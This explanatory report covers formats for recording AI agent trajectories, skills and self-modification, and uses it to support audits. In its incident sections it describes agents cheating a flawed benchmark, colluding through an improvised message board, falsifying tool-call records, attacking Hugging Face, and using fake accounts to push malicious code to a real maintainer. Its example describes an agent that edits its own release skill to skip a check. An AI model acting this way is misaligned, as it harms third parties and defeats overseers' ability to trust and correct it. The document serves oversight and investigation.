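# Shared Formats for AI Agent Logs, Skills and Self-Modification Records

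## Agent logs, skills and change records: what they are and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and chooses its next step based on the results. Coding agents, which write and test software, are the best-documented kind. While an agent works, the software around it usually writes a log. The agent may also load reusable instruction files, called skills, and it may edit those files, its own memory or its own code. Developers record these things in different ways, or not at all. A shared open format would let outsiders read any company's agent records with the same tools and interpret each field the same way.

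### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls the model writes, and passes back the results. Anthropic, which makes both the Claude models and a coding harness for them, Claude Code, notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and model together. An agent's log also reflects both, because the harness usually writes the log, and whoever builds the harness decides what the log includes.

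The log of one run is called a trajectory, transcript or trace, and it records prompts, tool calls, results and replies in order. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) divide each step into the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. The reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out a problem. Developers may keep it, summarise it or withhold it, so logs of equally long runs can differ a lot in how much they reveal.

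Trajectories are long. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents that ran on the code-hosting site GitHub, where a session is one execution of the agent. The sessions with a log averaged about 46 tool calls. A human reviewer normally sees only the pull request, the proposed change at the end, which does not show which files the agent read, whether it ran the tests, or what it did when they failed. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, because an early misreading can cause a failure dozens of steps later.

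A trajectory may not show what actually happened. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends by telling a customer that the flight is booked, but what matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied 45 real coding sessions and found 322 to-do items that agents had marked complete after editing code. For 186 of them, the log contained no check between the edit and the mark. Much of that work may have been fine, but a reader of the log has only the agent's claim that it was complete.

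### Skills, change records and digests

A skill is a reusable folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task, such as reviewing a contract or publishing a release. Anthropic introduced the idea in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made the Agent Skills format an open standard that December. The format requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md, with a name, a description and the instructions. At startup the agent sees only the name and description of each skill. If a task matches a skill, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. A list of installed skills is therefore weak evidence of which skills the agent used in a particular run, because it may have read one and ignored the rest.

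An agent with permission to write files can edit a skill like any other file, and can do the same with the memory notes that some harnesses let it keep between sessions. A change record is an entry that describes what an agent or its developer changed in the agent, which version they started from, why they changed it, and who approved it. A trajectory may well contain the raw edit among several dozen tool calls, without the reason or the approval.

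A digest identifies a particular version of a file. It is a short string computed from the file by a published formula. A digest made with SHA-256, a common choice, is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different digest, and anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation. A log that includes a skill's digest therefore identifies exactly which text the agent loaded, which the skill's name alone would not. The digest does not indicate the text's quality or author.

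### An example: sessions S1 and S2

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain a software package. On Monday, in session S1, the agent fixes a failing test. It also adds a line to its "release" skill, the instructions it follows when publishing the package. The new line makes the agent skip a check. On Wednesday, in a new session, S2, the agent loads the edited skill and ships a faulty package. On Friday an outside auditor has to explain why the agent shipped it.

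Today the auditor would start with a commit (a saved set of changes to the code) and a package. If the skill's folder sits in the project's repository, Monday's commit includes the new line, and a patient reader might notice it. Nothing in the commit or the package identifies the session, harness or model behind it. The trajectories of S1 and S2 are in a log somewhere, but the log contains neither the commit's identifier nor the package's. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) call a transcript with no link to its outcome "only a pile of logs". They are right that the link is missing, but they also have a commercial interest in it because both work at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and distributing software.

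The remaining option is to guess. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes one method, in which an AI judge reads a session's transcript beside a list of commits, compares the times, and decides whether the session wholly or partly produced those commits. The judge's prompt tells it to treat the transcript as evidence and ignore any instructions inside it, which is a sensible precaution for an AI auditor too. Timing is a poor guide by itself. Khan and K S looked for cases where one session reused a file that another had produced. Matching the files' content linked 24 pairs of sessions, but a rule that joined sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of them. The median gap was 8.8 days, much longer than a handover from Monday to Wednesday. Because the 24 pairs were found by matching content, there may be others that both methods missed.

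The sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of logs that developers chose to publish, include skill use only where the agent supports recording it. Even if S2's harness does, the log's entry is for "release", which was the skill's name both before and after Monday's edit, so the name doesn't show which version was used.

The one real exception is GitHub's own cloud agent, Copilot. Since March 2026, each of its commits has carried a link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The auditor could follow that link from Monday's commit directly to S1, but would still have to investigate to get from the package to S2, or from S2 back to S1.

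### Who holds the logs

The auditor also has to find the logs before software deletes them. Claude Code saves transcripts as unencrypted text on the user's computer and, by default, deletes them after 30 days. Users can shorten that period to a day or, according to Anthropic's description of the folder, stop the program from writing transcripts at all. Anthropic also keeps data on its own servers. According to its *Data usage* page, it keeps business customers' data for 30 days as standard, lets enterprise customers arrange for no retention, and keeps consumers' data for five years if they let the company train on it.

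The automatic clean-up does not delete the agent's memory files, so after a month a changed memory can still affect the agent when the transcript that would explain the change is gone. This is probably the simplest argument for storing change records separately from trajectories and keeping them longer.

With a cloud agent, the platform holds the logs instead. Anyone can read the logs on public GitHub repositories, and Richards and colleagues built their dataset from these. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes two ways for large business customers to get the prompts, responses and tool calls: a continuous stream to their own systems, or a request that returns the last 48 hours of data. If the company in the example relied on requests, the auditor could not retrieve Monday's session on Friday, and would depend on someone having turned on the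 stream before the problem occurred.

### What a standard can settle

A standard for these records could specify the syntax of the files, which fields are required and what they mean, how to prove that the records are sound, or who may read them. A format alone covers only the first two.

Syntax rules let a program read a file. One such rule is that every entry must be a JSON object, a common way of writing named fields as text. These rules are necessary, but they don't ensure that a log includes the information people need. In *AgentLogs*, more than 99.99% of log events parsed as valid JSON, but the model was not recorded for 25.3% of sessions, even though all the sessions came from one platform and nearly all used the same agent.

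A schema also lists the fields a record may or must contain, with their types and meanings. Even ordinary words need careful definitions. Richards and colleagues use "session" for one execution of the agent, while other studies use it for a whole conversation containing many executions, so their raw session counts are not comparable. "Edit" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a requested change or a completed one. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 file changes were requested but never succeeded, and a harness that logs only the start of an action would show all 40 as done.

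The schema that Kainan and Hershman propose requires the session's identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one timed event. The model and the commit that the session affected are optional in the session log, so S1's log could include every mandatory field and still be useless to the auditor. Kainan and Hershman leave the commit optional because it often does not exist yet when the session starts. Their proposal records the link in a separate signed statement, made after the commit, that cites each session log by its digest. This design seems reasonable, though the paper reports no deployment of it.

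Soundness requires integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since they were written, and completeness, meaning that every relevant event was recorded. Cryptography is good at protecting integrity. A signed statement about a file or event, known as an attestation, ties the content to whoever held the signing key, and a digest exposes later edits. Completeness is harder to establish. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that every relevant fact was included or that the claims are true. If S2 ran on a laptop without the logging software, the signed records would still be valid but would not include S2. A schema can reserve a field for a signature, but somebody still has to run the logging where the agent can't tamper with it, and the auditor needs grounds for trusting whoever runs it.

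Companies have good reasons to be careful about who may read the records. A trajectory can contain source code, customers' data and passwords. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of their 45 sessions, across 1,326 records. Converting such a file to a common format makes it easier for an outsider to use but no safer to share. Outsiders get access through a contract, a law or the company's goodwill.

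With a good format, the auditor could trace the package to S2, S2 to the exact text of the skill, and that text to S1. This works only if the logs exist and are accurate, and whoever holds them gives the auditor access.

### Who reads the records, and what they ask

Different readers have different questions about the same two sessions. In the table below, an "embedded evaluator" is an outside assessor with nearly the same access inside an AI company as an employee.

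| Reader | A question about S1 and S2 |
|---|---|
| The developer of the agent | Which instruction led the agent to skip the check, and which other sessions loaded it? |
| A customer | Which sessions affected the package we installed, and did a person review them? |
| Another developer | Could our agent weaken its own skills in the same way? |
| An embedded evaluator | How often does this agent edit its own checks, including in runs that nobody reported? |
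| An incident investigator | What happened, in what order, between Monday's edit and Wednesday's release? |
| A regulator | Did the company keep the logs it had to keep, for long enough? |

The developer gains least from a shared format because it built the private format and the tools that go with it. The embedded evaluator may not need a shared format either if the company provides its own tools and someone to explain them, although comparing two companies would be hard without one. The private format is an obstacle for the other readers, but they don't all need the same material. The customer might be satisfied with a signed list of sessions and reviewers. The investigator will want the full text of S1, including the chain of thought if the developer kept it, because a list wouldn't show why the agent added that line.

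The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator's question some legal basis. As Kainan and Hershman explain, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the other. The Act does not define a format for an agent's session. It also does not automatically cover a tool used to develop another product, so the agent in the example might fall outside it, and its logs could then lawfully be deleted after 30 days.

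## What an outside investigator needs from the records

The auditor in the example has two sessions to explain. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers set out to explain more than a thousand, from a real incident at the AI company OpenAI. They wrote with unusual frankness about the gaps they found in the records, so their report is a good test of what a shared format would add.

### The incident at OpenAI

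OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. A flaw in the benchmark made many tasks impossible to solve as intended, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages on the shared server they installed software from. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the server as a message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

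Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In July METR had published a post on how outsiders should investigate this kind of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said an investigator should first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. The investigator should then look for the cause, for instance a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected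 a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. The three researchers had six days on site, over three visits, and seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, what their reasoning was, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so most of METR's second task was excluded from the start.

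For those six days, the three investigators were close to being embedded evaluators, although they had to ask OpenAI staff to fetch data for them. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files and about 63,000 of which were individual messages. They also received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This was too much for them to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free API credits for calls to the company's models.

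### The obstacles

For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, and the result suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

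On the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The selection rule was much simpler this time and covered every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action behind them and six more to a likely author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had transcripts of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

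"PHASEONE", which recurred in messages, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had mistaken it for a stage of a joint project because the smaller set was missing transcripts. On the third visit, they also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool-call records that agents had falsified, in what looked like small tests.

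The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between, even though many runs lasted several days. OpenAI said it could not add them within its limits of time and computing. The investigators looked for points where a transcript showed the time because the agent had run a date command or received a dated reply from a website. They estimated the times of everything between two such points by counting steps. To test this method, they hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours.

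That is impressive, but the test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and errors are larger where known times are sparse. One event seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators could not tell whether the transcript was out of order, the estimate was wrong, or they had misread the event. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 sampled actions when asked, so the times apparently existed somewhere in its systems but not in the transcripts.

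Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a server, and containers sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset could also remove the latest part of the transcript, and some other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the activity of agents that had found the board. This loss hardly affects counts of categories of behaviour, but it matters more to someone looking for a single decisive action, which could easily be in the missing part.

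Attributing the messages took a lot of work. Each message was the name of a directory that an agent had created on the server, and it carried whatever pen name the agent had chosen. To learn who had written a message and who had acted on it, the investigators had to search separate transcripts for where it was written and where it was read. At first they weren't sure that a pen name always referred to the same agent. The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message, and after some cases of impersonation they devised a scheme for signing them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys, too late to help attribute most of the messages.

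OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the software server, but agents also passed some files to each other through outside services.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, so the investigators could not study how agents began using the boards or how far the compromise went. Some records from within the period were also missing, because on 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software server, which erased the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch, and for the rest of the period before it they had only OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

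About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This ruled out experiments such as giving the same model access to the same message board, with a task it could solve, to see whether it would still join in.

Finally, the AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when it described a malicious code submission to Hugging Face that had an innocuous label, it did not make clear that the label was a deception. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught no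 deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have. They also say that an investigation of this kind would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, which seems right given the volume of records.

### Which remedy fits which obstacle

Requests for "better logs" often combine four different remedies. A shared format adds required fields with agreed meanings. Better capture means a system records and keeps something it would otherwise have lost. An independent record is a second account of the same events, kept where the agent can't reach it. Wider access lets the investigator see or use something the company already has. Wijk and colleagues describe the obstacles but do not sort them by remedy, so the way they are sorted below is a matter of judgement.

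| Obstacle | Remedy that would have removed it | What a shared format would have added |
|---|---|---|
| No times on individual actions | Shared format | A required time on every entry |
| Activity lost in container resets or cut off early | Better capture, with entries stored outside the container as they occur | A standard way to mark a gap |
| Messages without a reliable author | Better capture, with the server noting which session made each entry | One session identifier for the transcript and the server |
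| Messages erased on 6 July | Better capture, with a copy made before the switch | Nothing |
| Messages sent through other channels | Independent record of network traffic | Nothing |
| Falsified tool-call records | Independent record of the calls | An identifier for matching the two records of each call |
| First transcripts covered about 30% of the activity | Wider access | A standard list of sessions, to show what was missing |
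| Dates set by the company | Wider access | Nothing |
| No use of the main model | Wider access | Nothing |
| Too much to read, and unreliable AI analysts | None of the four; more time and better analysts | Less guesswork in ordering and linking entries |

A shared format would have removed one of the ten obstacles. It would have eased five others, mostly by giving separate systems a common way to refer to the same session or call, and done nothing for the remaining four. Even the first row slightly overstates the benefit, since OpenAI could have included times in its own private format. Requiring a field helps only if developers would otherwise leave it out, as one did here.

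No standard for agent logs would have covered the message board, because the agents improvised it out of directory names and changed their conventions from day to day. The investigators sorted the entries by patterns in the text, but about 82,000 fitted no category. A format can cover the sanctioned record of each agent's actions, including creating an oddly named directory, but investigators have to reconstruct the message board from that record.

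The table also leaves out comparisons between companies, which are harder without a shared format. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder, and drew on information from four companies. Anyone comparing such incidents in detail might have to work out times and authors separately for each company's logs.

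Developers, too, can have trouble finding the right transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three break-ins to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the company reports no further cases of similar severity.

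An investigator needs the log to list the connections the agent actually made. In all four incidents, the test's designers believed the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it anyway, so a field copied from the settings would have been wrong. A shared format can define how to list connections, but the logging software must first capture them.

### Two assessments of one incident

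A different party held the records of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. UK AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, the institute found, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the institute found no real-world harm.

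On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an assessment. UK AISI had run the test and held the transcripts, and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions. The two teams also discussed their findings as they worked, and UK AISI was giving METR the transcripts for a third review. The two teams did not need a common format because both were reading the same files from one harness.

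They did need to agree on what they were counting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs out of 43, while the institute reports ten out of 122. The figures are compatible because Anthropic counts only the runs of Mythos 5, but a reader of both reports could easily think the two organisations disagree about the facts. Counting actions instead of runs would give another number.

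The hardest question was whether Mythos 5 had understood that its target was real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute still could not say. The transcript alone did not settle it, because Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", which could have been an honest mistake or a convenient excuse.

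UK AISI could still run the model, which the investigators at OpenAI could not, and it used a feature of long agent runs called compaction. When a run grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness has the model write a summary and continue from that. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before the malicious submission, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the run continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. But when they stopped the run and asked it directly, about four edits were enough to make it say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

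They explain this as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model settled on whatever conclusion let it continue the task. In one example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is fairly strong evidence of bias and not just carelessness.

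The experiment depended on details that a log could easily omit. After compaction, the model no longer sees the earlier conversation, only a summary of it. A log that keeps every original message but not the summary therefore doesn't show what the model could see, and nobody could restart the run from it. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they also needed the chain of thought to understand the incident, though they concede that it comes from the model under investigation and is hard to verify. They add that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's separate incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A developer that kept full transcripts only for sessions its monitor had flagged might therefore have no full transcript of such an incident.

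XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. In the institute's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also noted far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

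More detailed transcripts would not resolve the two organisations' disagreement about what caused a change between models. Järviniemi and colleagues lacked the information about training they needed to explain the change confidently. METR's July post had asked for access to that kind of information, which a record of one agent's run doesn't contain, however well designed its format is.

### The questions a format must let an outsider answer

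These cases suggest that, at a minimum, someone who has the records but no employee to explain them should be able to answer each question below. "Not recorded" is an acceptable answer if it is written in the record, since an empty field could also mean that nothing happened.

1. Which sessions ran in the period, and which of them are missing from the set provided?
2. Which model and harness ran each session, in which versions, and with which skills and memory files loaded?
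3. What instructions did the agent receive, and did each come from the developer, a user, a file or another agent?
4. What did the agent do, in what order, and at what time by which clock?
5. What result came back from each action, and which system recorded it?
6. What could the model see at each point, including any summary that had replaced earlier text?
7. Is the chain of thought raw, summarised or withheld?
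8. Which systems did the agent actually connect to, whatever its settings allowed?
9. Which other sessions did it exchange messages or files with, and what later came of its work?
10. What did the agent or its developer change in the agent's skills, memory or code, and who approved it?
11. Where are the gaps, and did a reset, a deletion, a redaction or a fault cause each one?

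## Choosing a format for agent trajectories

Several groups have published formats for agent trajectories, so anyone designing a shared standard would probably start from one of them. Four are worth comparing: OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), UK AISI's Inspect log, and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. All four can record much the same information, but they differ a lot in what they require, which matters because an auditor can count only on required information being present.

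### What each format is for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives companies a common way to collect performance data from running software. Its basic unit is the span, an operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of fields. Spans can nest, so the span for an agent's run contains smaller ones for each call to a model and each use of a tool. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, explains that a development team would want this when an AI feature has become slow or expensive and ordinary logs don't show which call is the cause.

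That purpose explains a default that is awkward for auditors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the fields for prompts, replies and system instructions "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless a developer turns them on. Holloran notes that the arguments of tool calls are also opt-in. He gives sensible reasons for this. Prompts contain personal data, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring tools, and the company that runs those tools may control access less strictly than the developer does.

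The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a renamed field for the model's provider. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in mid-2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means field names can change. Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. In October Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces from its Claude Platform to customers' own monitoring tools, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

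ATIF comes from Harbor, an open-source framework for running agents on test tasks. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* lists debugging, visualisation and training as the format's uses. An ATIF file is a numbered list of steps, each with a source (system, user or agent) and a message. An agent's step can also contain its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Harbor produces these files for six agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and includes a validator that checks whether a file follows the format. The format had reached version 1.8 by October 2026, when an unofficial package for that version, *atif*, appeared on PyPI. Two of the first four updates added token-level data, which is needed for training models but mostly not for auditing.

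Inspect is UK AISI's open-source framework for testing AI models. Its log records a whole evaluation, starting with the task, model and settings, followed by the messages, events and score for each attempt. Inspect produces this log automatically and includes a viewer for it. But the format would fit S2 poorly, because S2 was an ordinary working session with no evaluator's task or score.

The IETF draft is closest in purpose to an auditor's work. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a format that works across vendors and is meant to show that a recorded conversation is the one that took place. It defines five kinds of entry (messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events) and an optional signed wrapper. It also compares the logging rules in eleven legal and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act. The draft dates from February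 and expired on 29 August. The part that links lines of code to the conversations that produced them had not yet been tried on real session data.

### What each format requires

The table shows how the three formats other than Inspect treat the fields an investigator is most likely to need. "If available" means the software must fill in the field when it has the information. The ATIF column follows definitions published by the Go programming-language project (2026), which show the fields a program may omit.

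| Information | OpenTelemetry | ATIF | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | If available | Optional | Required |
| Model | If available | Optional | Required |
| Agent or harness version | If available | Required | Optional |
| Time of each action | Required (start and end) | Optional | Optional |
| Text of prompts and replies | Opt-in | Required | Optional |
| Arguments of each tool call | Opt-in | Required | Required |
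| Results of tool calls | Opt-in | Optional | Optional |
| Chain of thought | Opt-in | Optional | Optional |

As the row on times shows, ATIF and the IETF draft both allow records without times. Missing times were the one obstacle in the OpenAI investigation that a shared format could have removed, but OpenAI's transcripts could have followed either of these formats and still lacked them. ATIF's sample file for version 1.8 on PyPI has no times and no session identifier. The IETF draft includes timestamps in the minimum that records must support, because most of the frameworks Birkholz and colleagues studied call for them, but it makes the field optional on every entry. OpenTelemetry does better only because a span is by definition a timed operation.

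OpenTelemetry also provides the best record of what the model could see, if content recording is turned on. Each model call then has its own copy of the chat history, with the messages required to be in the order the model received them. If the harness had replaced the early part of S2 with a summary, the next span would contain the summary. This makes the logs repetitive, and a session with 46 model calls could store the user's original request 46 times. The copy may also be incomplete, because the conventions let the software filter or shorten messages. The ATIF definitions from Go have a flag for steps copied from an earlier context and a reference to a continuation file, but both are optional.

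Another weakness of the IETF draft by Birkholz and colleagues is that it uses the label "user" both for a human and for another agent passing on work, so the auditor couldn't tell from the label alone which had ordered the release. The draft also doesn't fix the names of system events. One company could log a "permission-change" where another logs an "access-update", and a search for either name would miss events recorded under the other.

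Even a field with a fixed name can mislead if developers fill it in differently. Holloran gives the example of input tokens. OpenAI's count includes tokens read from a cache, but Anthropic's doesn't. If a developer copies both counts into the same OpenTelemetry field, a heavily cached Claude call will appear to use very few input tokens. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the field includes cached tokens, but someone still has to write the code that adds them to Anthropic's count.

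None of the three formats requires a list of the systems an agent actually connected to or a note of where the record has gaps.

### Session S2 in two formats

The ATIF excerpt below shows the important part of S2, where the agent reads the edited skill and publishes the package. It omits the user's request, which would be step 1.

```json
{"step_id": 2, "timestamp": "2026-12-02T10:15:04Z", "source": "agent",
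 "message": "Reading the release instructions.",
 "tool_calls": [{"tool_call_id": "c1", "function_name": "read_file",
                 "arguments": {"path": "skills/release/SKILL.md"}}],
 "observation": {"results": [{"source_call_id": "c1",
                 "content": "... Skip the install check. ..."}]}},
{"step_id": 3, "timestamp": "2026-12-02T10:15:09Z", "source": "agent",
 "message": "Publishing the package.",
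 "tool_calls": [{"tool_call_id": "c2", "function_name": "run_command",
                 "arguments": {"command": "publish --no-install-check"}}],
 "observation": {"results": [{"source_call_id": "c2", "content": "Published."}]}}
```

Here is the same part of the session as OpenTelemetry spans with the default settings, slightly simplified. The span and field names follow the conventions, including those in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

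```text
invoke_agent release-agent    10:15:01 - 10:16:42   gen_ai.conversation.id = S2
  chat example-model          10:15:01 - 10:15:04   gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 5200
  execute_tool read_file      10:15:04 - 10:15:04
  chat example-model          10:15:04 - 10:15:09   gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 6100
  execute_tool run_command    10:15:09 - 10:16:40
```

The auditor could find the cause of the faulty package by searching the ATIF version for the word "skip". The spans show only that the agent read a file and then ran a command for 91 seconds. Converting the ATIF file into default spans removes the file's path, the text of the skill and the command, which is nearly everything the auditor wanted.

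Converting in the other direction is riskier because it can produce a false record. ATIF requires arguments for every tool call, and the spans have none. A carelessly written converter would fill the gap with empty brackets, which ATIF also uses for a call that takes no arguments, such as the request for the current time in the example on PyPI. The file would pass validation and indicate that the agent ran an empty command. A converter could instead put a note such as "not recorded" in one of ATIF's spare fields, but developers of other programs would have no reason to check for it there.

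Some information is lost even when the spans include all the content. An ATIF step has one timestamp, not a start and an end, so the 91 seconds can only be stored in a spare field. NVIDIA's *nat.atif* does this by putting the timing of each call in ATIF's "extra" section. The toolkit also relaxes some of the format's rules, so a file it accepts might fail Harbor's validator.

A second NVIDIA tool converts live events into ATIF. According to NVIDIA's *Module atif*, it skips the event that marks the start of a tool's execution and takes the call from the model's reply instead. The file therefore records the call as the model wrote it. The harness usually runs that call unchanged, but if it blocked or altered the call, an auditor would have to work that out from the result. Khan and K S found that agents do request file changes that are never made.

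### Native logs and portable copies

Harbor distinguishes between native and ATIF trajectories. A native trajectory is the harness's own session file, which Harbor can load without losing anything, but only into the same agent. An ATIF trajectory lets one agent continue from another's work, but Harbor has to convert it to the new agent's format first. The conversion keeps the messages, tool calls and tool results that the new agent supports, but it may drop system messages, images and details specific to one agent. Neither kind of file restores the contents of the sandbox, so anyone rerunning S2 would also need a copy of the project as it stood on Wednesday.

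An investigator would want both a portable copy of the trajectory and the native file. With the portable copy, the investigator can use the same tools on every company's agents, and can check the native file when something in the copy looks odd. For instance, if the harness lists the available skills in a system message, the converted copy could lack that list.

*Trajectory* (2026), from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, introduces a package that rewrites sessions for other agents to read. The package, released in July, drops duplicated data, encrypted reasoning and most of the harness's bookkeeping, and by default it shortens long tool results. It reduced a sample of Claude Code sessions from 951,115 tokens to 170,934, compared with 835,187 in ATIF. Letta wants agents to learn from past sessions using fewer tokens, and the package serves that purpose very well. Auditors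 should be more wary of it, because shortening a long tool result may remove a decisive line from the middle.

### An experiment with rewritten records

A shorter record can be easier to check than the original trajectory. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, October 2026) tests a way to check old trajectories against rules that didn't exist when the agents ran. First, a model reads each trajectory once and writes a "ledger", a short factual account of what the agent did. Later, a model receives a rule and the ledger, without the trajectory, and rates from 1 to 10 how likely it is that the agent did something wrong. The study used the same small model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, for both steps.

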